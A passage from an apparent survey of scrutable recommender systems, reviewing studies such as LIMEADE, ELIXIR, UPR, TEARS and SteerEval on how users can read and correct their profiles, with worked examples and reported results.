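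A simulation first tested the selections on 280 user-concept pairs. On average, the top 20 recommendations contained 36.67% of the documents on the concept. Selecting the concept raised this to 49.75%, and excluding it lowered it to 25.94%. Both changes were significant, but excluding a concept cut its presence in the top 20 by less than a third, which would disappoint someone who never wants to see the topic again. Replacing a concept with a near-synonym barely affected the accuracy of the recommendations, which is reassuring for people who only want to tidy the wording.

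Twenty computer science researchers then tried LACE and a simpler system in sessions of about an hour. The simpler system let them exclude papers from their history but had no concept profile. Each researcher named papers or authors that interested them. The team expanded these into 20 to 25 papers per system, partly at random, so that some would be unwanted and give people something to correct.

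On average, users deleted 5.15 concepts from their LACE profile and added 1.25, and 74.25% of the original concepts were correct and not redundant. They then looked at a first list of recommendations, saved the papers they wanted to read and adjusted the profile to find more:

| System | NDCG@5 of the first list | After adjustment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LACE | 50.93 | 74.83 | 23.90 |
| Excluding papers | 48.30 | 67.54 | 19.24 |

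The improvement within each system was statistically significant and far larger than the change in the film study. However, users had removed the wrong concepts before LACE produced its first list, so the gain of 23.90 reflects their later edits, not the correction of mistakes. Those edits were mostly selecting and excluding concepts (7.2 times on average), and users rarely added new ones (0.68 times). Someone who narrows an accurate profile to the one topic they want to read about today will get a better list without correcting any mistake.

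The difference between the two systems' gains was not significant. Excluding whole papers worked nearly as well as using a concept profile for people who had about twenty papers in their history and could skim them all in a few minutes. A concept profile should have a greater advantage when the history contains thousands of items, but the study did not test this.

LACE also does not always rank the full catalogue. Where a system had plenty of behavioural data, LACE alone was less accurate than matrix factorisation, and the best results came when matrix factorisation selected 100 documents and LACE reordered them. Users can then edit a readable profile and still never see a document they would want, because the matrix factorisation model, which they cannot read, has already excluded it.

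## Passing corrections to a model that users cannot read

Suppose a paper recommender explains a recommendation with the terms "robotics", "reinforcement learning" and "user study", and a researcher with no interest in robots removes "robotics". If the system ranks papers directly from the visible profile, it can set that term's weight to zero. This doesn't work if the system ranks with embeddings, because they have no single number for robotics.

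A corrected explanation does not determine which numbers in the model should change, because many different versions of the model would produce the same list of terms. Researchers have therefore tried to turn corrections into something the model can already use, such as training examples, ratings of pairs of items or a shift in the user's embedding.

### Turning a rejected term into a training example

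Lee, Downey and colleagues (2020), in *LIMEADE*, describe a method that works with any opaque model whose inputs and outputs are available and which the system can retrain. The name is a play on LIME, a method that explains one prediction by fitting a simple, readable model to the opaque model's behaviour on similar items. LIMEADE goes in the other direction:

1. The system fits a readable model, such as a weighted list of terms, to the opaque model's scores.
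2. It shows the person terms that contribute to a recommendation.
3. The person approves or rejects one of them.
4. The system finds or creates items that contain this term and labels them +1 or −1 to match the person's verdict. Items similar to the one on the screen get more weight.
5. It adds these items to the training data and retrains the opaque model.

The weighting in step 4 allows for advice that applies only to papers like the one it was given on. Someone who approves "BERT" under a paper on language processing means the language model, but in biology the same letters often refer to a gene.

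Lee and colleagues built LIMEADE into Semantic Sanity, the public recommender of computer-science papers discussed earlier. Semantic Sanity computes an embedding from each paper's title and abstract, and trains a classifier on the user's ratings to score the embeddings. A separate, readable model approximates these scores, using 20,000 words and two-word phrases as features. Each recommended paper comes with four terms, which the user can mark with a thumbs up or down. If the user rejects "robotics", the system takes the 100 papers with the highest TF-IDF values for that word, averages their embeddings and adds the result to the user's ratings as a single disliked paper.

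A simplified example shows what this can do. Suppose each embedding has three numbers, which happen to stand for robotics, reinforcement learning and translation, and the researcher's weights for them are (0.5, 0.8, 0.6). The average robotics paper is (0.8, 0.6, 0), because many robots learn by reinforcement. If retraining subtracts half of this average from the weights, they become (0.1, 0.5, 0.6), with these effects on three papers:

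| Paper | Embedding | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arms | (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Game-playing by reinforcement learning | (0, 1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Machine translation | (0, 0, 1) | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The paper on robot arms drops in the ranking, as the researcher wanted. But the paper on games also loses first place, even though she never objected to reinforcement learning.

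### People felt more in control, but their feeds were no better

To test LIMEADE with users, Lee and colleagues asked 21 people who read computer-science papers to build a feed on a topic of their choice, such as the moderation of online communities. Each participant used two versions of Semantic Sanity for up to ten minutes each. Both versions started from the same three papers and let people rate further papers, but only one showed terms and let people rate those too. Participants then said which version they preferred in several respects:

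| Question | Version without terms | Version with terms |
|---|---|---|
| Which gave you more control? | 0 | 21 |
| Which do you trust more? | 4 | 17 |
| Which is more transparent? | 3 | 18 |
| Which makes you more confident that you are not missing relevant papers? | 3 | 18 |
| Which is more intuitive? | 12 | 9 |

Every difference except the last was statistically significant.

The participants also rated the top 20 recommendations from each of their two feeds without knowing which feed each came from. The version without terms scored slightly higher on both measures of ranking quality, but neither difference was significant. The unanimous verdict on control is therefore evidence of how people felt about the tool, not of better recommendations.

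The terms may be part of the problem. Ten participants criticised their quality, including five who found them too general. Four said that rating a term changed the feed too much, an effect Lee and colleagues later reduced. Participants also made about the same total number of ratings with either version, so ratings of terms largely replaced ratings of papers.

The study had no version that showed terms without letting people rate them, so its results don't separate the effect of seeing an explanation from the effect of acting on it. One participant called the explanations "especially useful in their capacity as decisions rather than just explanations". On average, participants who put more trust in the version with terms had rated 5.4 more terms than those who put more trust in the other version. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that being able to give advice mattered, but people may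 also use a feature more when they like it.

Records from the public website gave a more favourable result. Lee and colleagues took 30 feeds whose owners had rated at least one term, trained the recommender with and without the rated terms, and tested how well it ranked other papers the owners had rated. When the recommender had only two rated papers to learn from, adding the terms raised its NDCG from 0.884 to 0.899, and when it had ten, from 0.908 to 0.913. The improvement was significant only when the researchers combined the results for different numbers of rated papers.

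An experiment with image classifiers showed a similar pattern. When a classifier had been given just two labelled images, simulated advice about parts of images improved its accuracy by 9.33% on average, compared with 8.21% for two more labelled images. After ten images, advice was not significantly better than further labels. Readable advice seems to help most when the system has little data about what the person wants. None of these experiments tested whether it helps someone correct a mistaken interest after years of use, when the system has much more data.

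### Rating what two items have in common

Rejecting a term works only if the system has a suitable one. *ELIXIR* (Ghazimatin, Saha Roy and colleagues, 2021) instead asks people to rate how similar a recommended item is to a past item that the system offers as its explanation.

In an example from the ELIXIR paper, a film service recommends *Fight Club* to Alice because she liked *Seven Years in Tibet*, *The Prestige* and *Pulp Fiction*. *Fight Club* shares an actor with the first, a surprise ending with the second and violence with the third. Alice hates violence but liked *Pulp Fiction* for its cast and dark comedy. If she rejected *Fight Club* outright, the system would not learn why, and if she withdrew her rating of *Pulp Fiction*, she would falsely imply that she did not like it. ELIXIR lets her say that she dislikes what *Fight Club* has in common with *Pulp Fiction* and likes what it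 shares with the other two films.

The system then learns a list of numbers w for Alice, which it adds to the embedding of every film. It looks for the w that minimises

(1/m) × Σ F(i, j) × [cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) − cos(vᵢ + w, vⱼ + w)] + γ‖w‖²

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are the embeddings of the two films in a pair, m is the number of pairs with feedback, and F is positive if Alice likes the similarity and negative if she dislikes it. The bracket compares the similarity before and after the adjustment. The expression gets smaller when the films in a disliked pair move apart or those in a liked pair move together. The last term, a constant γ times the sum of the squares of the numbers in w, discourages drastic changes.

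Suppose the three numbers in an embedding stand for violence, surprise endings and dark comedy. *Fight Club* is (2, 1, 0) and *Pulp Fiction* is (2, 0, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0.8. Adding w = (−1, 0, 0) to each gives (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), which lowers the similarity to 0.5. If γ is 0.1 and this is the only pair, the expression falls from 0 to −0.3 + 0.1 = −0.2, so this adjustment is better than none.

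Since nobody can rate every pair, the system also spreads each rating to similar pairs. It then simulates a random walk that starts from Alice, moves to films she has liked and from there to similar ones, and it recommends the films the walk reaches most often. Alice's adjusted similarities make the walk less likely to reach films that resemble her favourites mainly in their violence.

Ghazimatin and colleagues tested this with 25 computer-science students, who each named 50 films and 50 books they liked. In each domain, the students rated 30 recommendations and how each one resembled ten items from their own history. Five of these were the system's explanations, and the other five were the items least similar to the recommendation. The researchers then generated new recommendations from different parts of this feedback and asked the students to rate them. The table gives the average share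 of the top five that students liked:

| Feedback used | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|
| 30 recommendations | 0.368 | 0.336 |
| 30 pairs (one explanation for each recommendation) | 0.592 | 0.528 |
| 150 pairs (five explanations for each recommendation) | 0.512 | 0.600 |

Students liked about three of the top five films when the system used feedback on pairs, compared with fewer than two when it used the same number of ratings on single films. This is a significant improvement in the recommendations themselves, which the blind ratings in the LIMEADE study did not show.

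Some of the advantage may come from a weak comparison, because this recommender could not use negative ratings of single items. A system that learned from dislikes might have narrowed the gap. The catalogue was also small, with 621 films. The students spent ten hours per domain on 330 ratings, or nearly two minutes on each, although Ghazimatin and colleagues describe the feedback as lightweight.

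The main limitation for scrutability is that Alice cannot read w. The system might have learned that she dislikes violence or that she dislikes films from the 1990s, since either would explain her answer. She can only find out which by watching what it recommends next.

### Shifting the user's vector away from a keyword

Critiquing lets people say what is wrong with a recommendation, for example that a restaurant is too expensive. Early systems needed a list of attributes for every item. *Latent Linear Critiquing for Conversational Recommender Systems* (Luo, Sanner and colleagues, 2020) adapted the idea to embeddings, and *A Ranking Optimization Approach to Latent Linear Critiquing for Conversational Recommender Systems* (Li, Sanner and colleagues, 2020) refined the method.

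The system collects phrases such as "taco" or "quick service" from reviews. By comparing the phrases that people use with their embeddings, it learns to convert any phrase into a list of numbers of the same length as a user's embedding z. When the user rejects a phrase, the system computes such a list, z₁, and combines the two:

new user embedding = θ₀z + θ₁z₁

Each further critique adds another term. In the simplest version, all the weights θ are equal and add up to 1.

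Suppose a user's embedding is (0.8, 0.6). A taco restaurant with the embedding (1, 0) scores 0.8, and a gelato shop with (0, 1) scores 0.6. When the user rejects "taco", the system converts the rejection into (−0.6, 0.2) and averages it with the user's embedding. The result is (0.1, 0.4), so the gelato shop now leads by 0.4 to 0.1. But the conversion is only an estimate from other people's reviews. If it had produced (−0.1, −0.2), the average would have been (0.35, 0.2), and the taco restaurant would have stayed ahead.

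Li and colleagues point out that simple averaging cannot guarantee that items with the rejected phrase will drop. Their method therefore looks for weights that lower the scores of items known to have the phrase and raise the scores of others. This doesn't guarantee it either, because it may be impossible to meet all these conditions at once.

The method was tested with simulated users on 7,456 items from the review site Yelp. Each simulated user had a target item and could make up to ten critiques, always choosing the phrase that best distinguished the current recommendation from the target. The target reached the top 20 in 13.4% of sessions, compared with 8.6% for simple averaging. Even the better method usually failed, although these users knew exactly what they wanted and which phrase to reject. *Self-Supervised Bot Play for Conversational Recommendation with Justifications* (2021) also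 reports that the original method took about ten times as long as alternatives based on neural networks.

The experiment measured how well critiques help someone find one particular item in a single session. Someone who rejects "taco" while searching for a gelato shop may still like tacos, so a service would need to ask before turning a critique into a lasting edit.

### Reading interests out of a course recommender

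An older system, the Berkeley course recommender of Pardos and colleagues, shows that making an opaque model readable does not by itself let users correct it. The recommender used a recurrent neural network, which processes a student's courses semester by semester, summarises them in a list of numbers called the hidden state, and uses those numbers to predict the student's next courses. Students who tried an early version wanted to know why it suggested particular courses.

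Pardos and colleagues trained the network to predict both courses and the words in course descriptions. They used the most probable words to describe the student's interests. For one cognitive science student, the words included "language" and "logic" in the second year and "cognition" and "psychology" in the third. The extra task did not make the course predictions less accurate. However, the lists also contained words such as "introduction", "problem" and "well", which any student would find hard to confirm or reject.

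Students could not edit these words, and deleting one would not have changed their recommendations, because the network computes both the words and the courses from the hidden state. Pardos and colleagues left for future work a way for students to change the model's view of them.

They did offer a separate control, in which students named a subject they liked and one they disliked. The system represented each subject by the average embedding of its courses and scored each course by

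score = distance from the disliked subject − distance from the liked subject

When a student asked for economics courses close to public policy and far from statistics, the system ranked courses on American economic history and global inequality highest. The request changed the ranking but did not change the hidden state.

### When the explanation is wrong about the model

An inaccurate explanation can lead someone to remove the wrong interest, as with the misleading label "Because you follow local news". A readable model that only approximates the opaque one carries the same risk. For example, it might attribute a researcher's unwanted papers on hospital robots to "robotics", when the opaque model recommends them because their embeddings are similar to those of medical papers she once rated highly. If she rejects "robotics", the system removes the papers on factory robots that she enjoys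 and continues to recommend medical papers.

Semantic Sanity adds to this risk by choosing terms at random, with probabilities proportional to the fourth power of their contributions. A term that contributes twice as much as another is 16 times as likely to appear, but the weaker one sometimes appears instead. Lee and colleagues use the term "explanation-action tradeoff" for this conflict between giving accurate explanations and giving users varied terms to rate.

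LIMEADE can still learn from a correction when its explanation is wrong, because it treats a rejected term as information about the person, not the model. If the researcher had no interest in robots, her rejection of "robotics" would be a valid training example even if the term had played no part in the recommendation. The harm arises when people reject a term they like or are neutral about because they believe it is causing bad recommendations. Giving extra weight to nearby items could limit the damage by applying the rejection mainly to papers like the one on the screen. But Semantic Sanity loses most of this protection because it uses a single average of 100 papers from its whole corpus for each term.

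Another answer is to take the explanations from the recommender's own calculation. ELIXIR does this with the same kind of random walk, which finds the past items that contributed most to a recommendation. This avoids the problem with post-hoc explanations that Ghazimatin warned about. It is less clear how much the accuracy of the explanations contributed to ELIXIR's results. For films, pairing the recommendations with the least similar items from the student's history worked almost as well as the real explanations (0.504 against 0.512). The real explanations had a clearer advantage when the system combined feedback on pairs with ratings of single films (0.544 against 0.488).

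More recent work tries to make the model's own numbers readable. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that converts an embedding into a much longer list in which only a few numbers are active, and then reconstructs the embedding from that list. The individual numbers in the long list often correspond to recognisable concepts. Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026), in *From Knots to Knobs*, placed one inside a collaborative filtering model, between the part that summarises a person's history and the part that scores items. Changing a number in the list therefore changes the calculation itself and not just a description of it. To strengthen a concept, the system computes

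new list = (1 − α) × old list + α × concept

where the old list adds up to 1, the concept is a list with 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere, and α sets the strength of the change. With α = 0.15, a person's list of (0.6, 0.4, 0) becomes (0.51, 0.34, 0.15) when the third concept is strengthened. For a fan of classic Hollywood films, strengthening "David Lynch" by this amount brought *Mulholland Drive* into the recommendations.

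Making the numbers readable slightly reduced accuracy. With 32 active numbers per person, one model kept 95% of its original recall, the share of relevant films that it found. The approach may also work for matrix factorisation. Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, applied a related autoencoder to a model of fashion purchases and found numbers linked to women's products. Changing these numbers altered the gender mix of the recommendations but left most of the recommended items the same. *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* (2025) reports numbers for genres, popularity and trends over time, but calls its attempts to change recommendations with them preliminary.

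These methods still have to attach names to the numbers, and the names can be wrong. Spišák and colleagues matched numbers to tags that users had given to films. Choosing the number that best represented each tag worked well for steering one of their two models but failed completely for the other, because many tags shared the same number. A user of the second model who asked for more of one kind of film could get another kind instead. In the reported experiments, they only strengthened concepts, so the results do not show how well the method would remove an interest that the system inferred by mistake.

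## Profiles written in free text by language models

A system that ranks with hidden numbers has to translate a person's written corrections into those numbers, and the translation can go wrong. In 2022, Radlinski and colleagues proposed removing this step by using the strict design mentioned earlier, in which the system ranks items using only a short text about the person.

### Writing the profile and ranking from it

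The proposal divides recommendation into two tasks:

1. **Writing.** The system receives a person's ratings, reviews or viewing times, together with descriptions of the items, and writes a summary of the person's preferences within a fixed length.
2. **Ranking.** The system receives only the summary and puts the candidate items in order.

The person can read the summary and change anything in it before the system uses it to make recommendations. Radlinski and colleagues illustrate this with an invented viewer who liked *The Shawshank Redemption* but disliked *The Hangover*, *Saving Private Ryan* and *Memento*. In the first summary, the viewer likes films about prison and dislikes romantic comedies, films about the Second World War and complicated plots. The viewer rewrites it to exclude drunken behaviour and young people's antics but welcome more refined romantic comedies. The recommendations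 then include *Roman Holiday*.

The writing task includes a length limit by definition. Without one, a system could write out the person's whole history in sentences, which would be readable but far too long for anyone to check.

Free text can express things that tags cannot. In another invented example, someone enjoys outdoor markets on sunny days but would not travel far for one. The film viewer likes Pixar films but has seen them all, and wants cheerful science fiction, especially at the end of the week. People can also distinguish between disliking and hating something, or describe aspirations that their behaviour does not show yet, such as the listener's wish to get to know opera. However, the ranking model can act on conditions like those for the outdoor market only if it has the right information, such as the weather and the distance.

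Ranking from a whole profile is also harder than answering a search query, because a profile lists alternatives, while a query usually lists conditions that a single result should meet. If someone's profile mentions musicals and brewery tours, for example, a good recommendation can match just one of them.

### A system built from reviews

Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*, built a system of this kind called UPR. It uses reviews of films on Amazon and of hotels on TripAdvisor:

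1. A program takes one key word from each review, such as "pool" from a sentence praising a hotel's swimming pool. It ranks these words by how often the person uses them and how strong and consistent the person's ratings are, using a formula adapted from Balog and colleagues.
2. A language model with 7 billion parameters (Llama 2 or Mistral) receives five reviews for each of the top five words. It summarises the person's general preferences in a first-person paragraph of up to 200 tokens, which are words or parts of words.
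3. A smaller language model, GPT-2, receives this profile and the title of an item, and predicts the rating the person would give. The researchers trained it on real ratings.

Predictions from the text profiles were slightly less accurate than those from matrix factorisation. For films, the root mean squared error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, was 0.944 stars with text profiles and 0.925 with matrix factorisation. For hotels, the figures were 0.804 and 0.786.

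To test edits, Ramos and colleagues selected 200 people whose profiles did not mention a certain feature, such as comedy, and had a language model add to each profile that the person liked it. UPR then ranked 100 items with the feature and 100 without. Every feature they tested made up a larger share of the top ten after the edit.

Edits in the other direction had a much weaker effect. When a language model turned a stated liking into a dislike, the feature's share of the top ten fell only slightly. Ramos and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which the average rating was 4 out of 5 and nearly all profiles contained only likes. This seriously weakens scrutability, because many people open their profile to get rid of something. Ramos and colleagues did not test deleting an interest, as the news reader would do with the illness.

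### What the reproduction found

Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, repeated the work with the original profiles and confirmed the accuracy results. UPR's error was 0.952 stars for films and 0.809 for hotels, and matrix factorisation remained slightly more accurate. Five more training runs from different random starting points gave nearly the same results. The original code had used the test data to monitor training by mistake, which Mamie and van den Bergh corrected. They could not rerun two of the original comparison systems because the published code did not include them.

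One of their additional experiments casts doubt on what these accuracy scores mean. Replacing the profile with the person's own reviews left the ranking score unchanged, at an NDCG of 0.928. Replacing it with other people's reviews of the film raised the score to 0.934, even though the model then had no information about the person. The test ranks only films that the person had already chosen and reviewed, and a model can do well by knowing which ones people generally rate highly. Rating errors were larger in this experiment than in the main reproduction, for unexplained reasons, so its scores are best compared only with each other.

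Mamie and van den Bergh then tested whether edits change the ranking. They started with a short profile about romantic comedies, changed it to include action scenes and fast-paced thrillers, and finally replaced it with one that named crime and mystery thrillers as the favourite genre. For each version, UPR predicted ratings for 110 films in each of three genres. The averages were:

| Films | Romance profile | Romance with action | Crime profile |
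|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 4.10 | 4.28 | 4.16 |
| Action | 4.01 | 4.20 | 4.07 |
| Crime | 4.00 | 4.20 | 4.09 |

The edits clearly changed the ratings, but by about the same amount in every genre. Romance films had the highest average rating even when the profile named crime as the favourite genre. Crime films made up 28% of the top 50 before the edits and 30% afterwards. No difference between genres was statistically significant.

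To find the reason, they computed ratings for 25 real profiles and 24 films and split the variation into three parts:

predicted rating = average + film effect + profile effect + match between the two

The film effect and the profile effect each accounted for 48% of the variation. The match accounted for the remaining 4%, or 16% when the model also received descriptions of the films. The profile effect raises or lowers all of a person's ratings equally, so it cannot change their order, and only the match can move crime films up for one person and down for another.

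They also bypassed the text and shifted the model's internal numbers from "romance" towards "crime". Based on those numbers, a simple classifier's confidence that the profile was about crime rose from 6% to 100%, though the way they chose the shift partly guaranteed this. On average, the crime films moved no more than 0.2 places out of 330.

A final test measured whether UPR personalises its rankings at all. For each of 200 people, UPR ranked one item the person had liked alongside 99 they had never interacted with. On average, it placed the liked item above 54% of the others when it had only titles, and above 51% when it also had descriptions, which is no better than chance. Ranking by popularity placed the liked item above 70% of the others. Weighted matrix factorisation, which learns to put items people chose above items they did not, placed it above 81%.

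Mamie and van den Bergh blame the regression objective, which trains UPR to predict numerical ratings. All the training examples are items that people chose, so they include no poor matches, such as a horror film offered to someone who avoids horror. UPR can keep its errors low by learning which people give high ratings and which films receive them. Ordinary matrix factorisation trained on ratings also reached only 55%, which suggests that the text is not the cause. The obvious remedy is to train UPR to rank chosen items above others, but Mamie and van den Bergh have not tested this.

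The paper nevertheless concludes that people can modify their profiles to steer the predictions towards reality. Its own tests contradict this for rankings. As it says earlier, a user's edit changes "how generously they are modeled rather than what they are recommended".

This is hard to reconcile with the original finding that adding a preference changed the top ten. Ramos and colleagues edited 200 existing profiles and took the features from reviews, while the reproduction edited a single invented profile and took the genres from film descriptions. The reproduction did not rerun the original edit test, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

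### Mixing the text with a hidden vector

Penaloza, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *TEARS*, give up the requirement that the text be the only basis for recommendation. A large language model receives up to 50 of a person's ratings with titles and genres, and writes a summary of about 200 words on the genres, plots and themes the person likes and dislikes. The instructions tell it not to name titles. One neural network converts the summary into a vector zₛ, and another converts the ratings themselves into a hidden vector zᵣ. The system combines them as

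z = α × zₛ + (1 − α) × zᵣ

and computes a score for every item from z. With α = 1 it uses only the text, and with α = 0 only the hidden vector. During training, a penalty keeps the two vectors close together so that mixing them makes sense. Without this penalty, edits in one test had little more than half their usual effect.

If an edit changes zₛ by some amount, it changes z by only α times that amount. Suppose a vector has one number for horror and one for drama. A viewer's summary gives (0.9, 0.1) and the hidden vector is (0.8, 0.3). The viewer rewrites the summary to prefer drama, which changes its vector to (0.1, 0.9), while the hidden vector stays the same. These are the results for three values of α:

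| α | Horror | Drama |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.45 |

At α = 0.25, horror still comes first, although the viewer's summary now favours drama.

The hidden vector is still useful because it holds details of the history that a 200-word summary leaves out. The next table shows results for one version of TEARS, with summaries by Llama 3.1 and accuracy measured as NDCG@20. To measure the effect of an edit, the researchers had a language model swap each person's favourite and least favourite genres in the summary, then recorded how much the newly favoured genre gained in the top 20, on a scale from 0 to 1.

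| Dataset | Accuracy: hidden model alone | Accuracy: text only | Accuracy: best mix | Effect of edit: text only | Effect of edit: α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 0.264 | 0.272 | 0.282 (α = 0.54) | 0.614 | 0.222 |
| Netflix (films) | 0.540 | 0.509 | 0.544 (α = 0.32) | 0.232 | 0.086 |
| Goodbooks (books) | 0.176 | 0.160 | 0.179 (α = 0.22) | 0.275 | 0.119 |

A mix was the most accurate option on all three datasets, but at α = 0.5 an edit had less than half the effect it had with text only. For Netflix and Goodbooks, the most accurate mix gives the text even less weight, so a designer who chooses α for accuracy alone will weaken people's corrections. Penaloza and colleagues suggest that people could set α themselves.

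Another experiment tested small edits. For a film ranked between 100th and 500th, a language model wrote five words about its plot or themes and replaced one sentence of the summary with them. In one example, adding "self-worth, community, sacrifice, redemption, family" raised *It's a Wonderful Life* from 259th place to 235th, where the viewer would still be unlikely to see it.

### Measuring steerability

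Most early tests of edits used familiar genres, for which a service could just as well offer a filter. Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026), in *SteerEval*, test steerability on 19 film genres and 75 content warnings from the website Does the Dog Die, such as "someone has an eating disorder". The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters) writes a profile from 50 films that a person has rated.
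2. An edit asks for more or less of one topic. It is either a fixed sentence at the end of the profile, a sentence by a language model, or a language model's rewrite of the whole profile.
3. The recommender ranks the same 100 films before and after the edit, using titles and short descriptions. Half of them fit the topic.
4. The researchers compare the two rankings by AUC, the share of all pairs of a fitting and a non-fitting film in which the fitting one ranks higher.

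AUC is 1 if all the films that fit the topic come first, 0 if they all come last, and about 0.5 for a random order. A successful edit raises AUC when it asks for more of a topic and lowers it when it asks for less. With ten people for each topic, there were 940 trials in each direction. In the default set-up, the edit was a fixed sentence and a language model predicted a rating for each film.

| Set-up | Change in AUC: "more" | Change in AUC: "less" |
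|---|---|---|
| Default | +0.048 | −0.027 |
| Ranking by embedding similarity | +0.064 | +0.047 |
| Language model rewrites the whole profile | +0.059 | −0.038 |
| Default, genres only | +0.110 | −0.065 |
| Default, content warnings only | +0.032 | −0.017 |
| Default, with each film labelled for the topic | +0.130 | −0.168 |

The default set-up worked on average, but the effect was small. Out of 2,500 pairs of one film that fits the topic and one that doesn't, asking for more of the topic put about 119 more pairs in the desired order, and asking for less put about 67 more in the desired order. For 18 of the 94 topics, asking for less did not reduce the topic at all.

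When a request was for less of something, embedding similarity moved the unwanted films up instead of down, probably because a profile that says "The user does not want to see horror movies" is closer in meaning to a horror film than one that never mentions horror. Penaloza and colleagues had the same problem with short requests such as "less horror". They solved it by subtracting the text's vector from the hidden vector, but a working service would first have to recognise that the request was negative.

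Missing information about the films explains many of the other failures. A request to avoid films in which the dog dies changed AUC by only 0.0011, or about three pairs in 2,500, because short plot descriptions rarely mention the dog. Requests to avoid films with a particular content warning became about ten times as effective when each film was labelled for that topic. Larger language models may contain more information about individual films, but Zhou and colleagues did not test any.

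The language model sometimes refused to make the edit, especially when the request was for more content involving prejudice, graphic images or certain mental health topics. The researchers removed 53 of the original 128 content warnings because more than a quarter of the responses contained refusals or gross misunderstandings, so the results above describe the easier topics.

An edit can also disturb preferences it was not meant to change. To check for this, Zhou and colleagues tracked the rank of the film each person watched next, comparing it only with films in the same group, either those that fitted the edited topic or those that did not. In three of four cases, the film's average position changed by one place or less. In the fourth, where people asked for more of a topic and the film fitted it, the film dropped by an average of 3.4 places among the 50. The edit had moved the recommendations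 towards the topic in general but made them slightly less suited to what the person liked within it.

A language model that rewrites the whole profile may alter statements the user didn't ask it to change. In one example from Ramos and colleagues, a language model asked to add a liking for comedy also removed the person's admission that they tend to be critical. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) found few such changes in profiles for the fashion retailer H&M. Two language models compared the profiles before and after edits to colours and clothing categories, and judged that at least 98% of the edits had preserved everything else. However, no person checked these judgements, and colours are easier to isolate than tastes in film.

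### Recommending papers from a researcher's profile

Arustashvili and Balog (2025), in *SciNUP*, examine the ranking task on its own, using scientific papers. They took 1,000 authors with at least ten papers each on the preprint server arXiv. From the titles and abstracts of each author's earlier papers, GPT-4o or Llama 4 wrote a description of the author's research interests. The recommender had to find papers that the author went on to cite in later work, among 1,000 candidates mostly from the same fields. These are some of the results:

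| Method | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| BM25, which matches words | 0.287 |
| RM3, which adds words from the first results to the search | 0.325 |
| SciBERT, which compares embeddings of profile and paper | 0.102 |
| BGE-MiniCPM, a neural network that reads profile and paper together | 0.354 |
| GPT-4o mini, which reorders the top 100 from BM25 | 0.354 |
| Combination of RM3, BGE-MiniCPM and GPT-4o mini | 0.448 |

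Word matching did almost as well as the best single methods, and combining the methods worked much better than using any one alone because they did well for different authors. But the combination complicates scrutability, because a user can't tell how an edit affected each method. A researcher who changes "transformer" to "power transformer" might change the word matches a lot and the neural network's scores very little, and the combined list would not show which method's scores had changed.

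Broad profiles gave worse results than narrow ones with every type of method. Arustashvili and Balog suggest that a single text about several unrelated topics makes a poor query. A designer could rank papers separately for each topic, but the study did not try this.

SciNUP does not test edits to the profiles, and the researchers they describe never saw them. Citations are also an imperfect record of interests, because researchers cite some papers out of duty and read many that they never cite.

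### False statements, omissions and misreadings

Language models can write statements that sound right but are false. Ramos and colleagues noticed that their models sometimes added actors and characters that the reviews had not mentioned. These additions may be correct, but wrong ones look just as convincing. Explanations can contain similar errors. When Radlinski and colleagues asked the language model LaMDA for films in which the murderer is involved from the beginning, it recommended *Se7en* and wrote that the killer is revealed at the start, although this happens much later.

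Vague statements in a profile are harder for users to catch than false ones. A sample profile from Zhou and colleagues describes the user as having "a strong affinity for timeless, character-driven stories". Few people would object to this description, but it gives little indication of which films the user wants to see.

People tend to recognise themselves in what language models write about them. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of thousands of American users of a video platform. The researchers grouped each person's recent videos by similarity, and a language model described the interest each group reflected. Among people who remembered watching the videos, over 80% said the description summarised them very or extremely closely. Only 71% expressed a strong interest in watching more on the topic, so some people evidently found the description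 accurate but did not want more of the same. Respondents answered questions about one group of videos at a time, not about a complete profile.

Users may also recognize themselves in a profile that does not lead to good recommendations. According to Arustashvili and Balog, the user study in *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between how well listeners thought a profile represented them and how well it worked for recommending music.

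Omissions are difficult to notice because the text seems complete. UPR's profiles cover five features, so they leave out a sixth interest, however strong. They also leave out any interest the person never wrote about. In early experiments, Penaloza and colleagues found that the same language model could write two significantly different summaries of one person, especially from a long history. Chance therefore partly determines what a person can check, and an interest they corrected may return when the system writes a new version.

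A recommender may interpret a profile differently from how the user meant it. Radlinski and colleagues point out that "Star Wars" can mean a film, a series or a fictional universe, and that people differ over what is "funny". A viewer who likes dry humour could approve the sentence "I like funny films" and get slapstick recommendations. Rereading the profile would not reveal the problem, because the viewer would still agree with it. Radlinski and colleagues therefore want tests of scrutability to include whether the system interprets the text correctly, and suggest that systems state their assumptions when a word is ambiguous.

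### Simulated edits and real ones

All the edits in these studies came from researchers or language models. Experimenters can therefore run thousands of trials under the same conditions, but simulated edits differ from those of real users in several ways.

The first difference is that TEARS makes a reasonable description false, by swapping someone's favourite and least favourite genres, instead of correcting a mistake. This shows whether the ranking follows the text, but not whether a person would find a mistake in 200 fluent words or get recommendations that suit them better after fixing it.

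Simulated edits are also unusually clear. Zhou and colleagues adjusted the wording of their fixed sentences to get the strongest effect, and each sentence names exactly one topic. The news reader might instead write "enough hospital stuff for now", and the system would have to work out which articles count and how long "for now" lasts. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not cover requests such as "less of what's currently popular" or for no more than two films a week.

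The quality of the editor also matters. Penaloza and colleagues do not compare their results for GPT-4 and Llama, because each model made its own edits and one may be the better editor. A person who hastily types two words on a phone may do worse than either model.

In some ways, simulations may underestimate what people can achieve. A real user who sees that an edit changed the list too little can try again, whereas the simulated user gets one attempt. Real users also know which films they were hoping to find.

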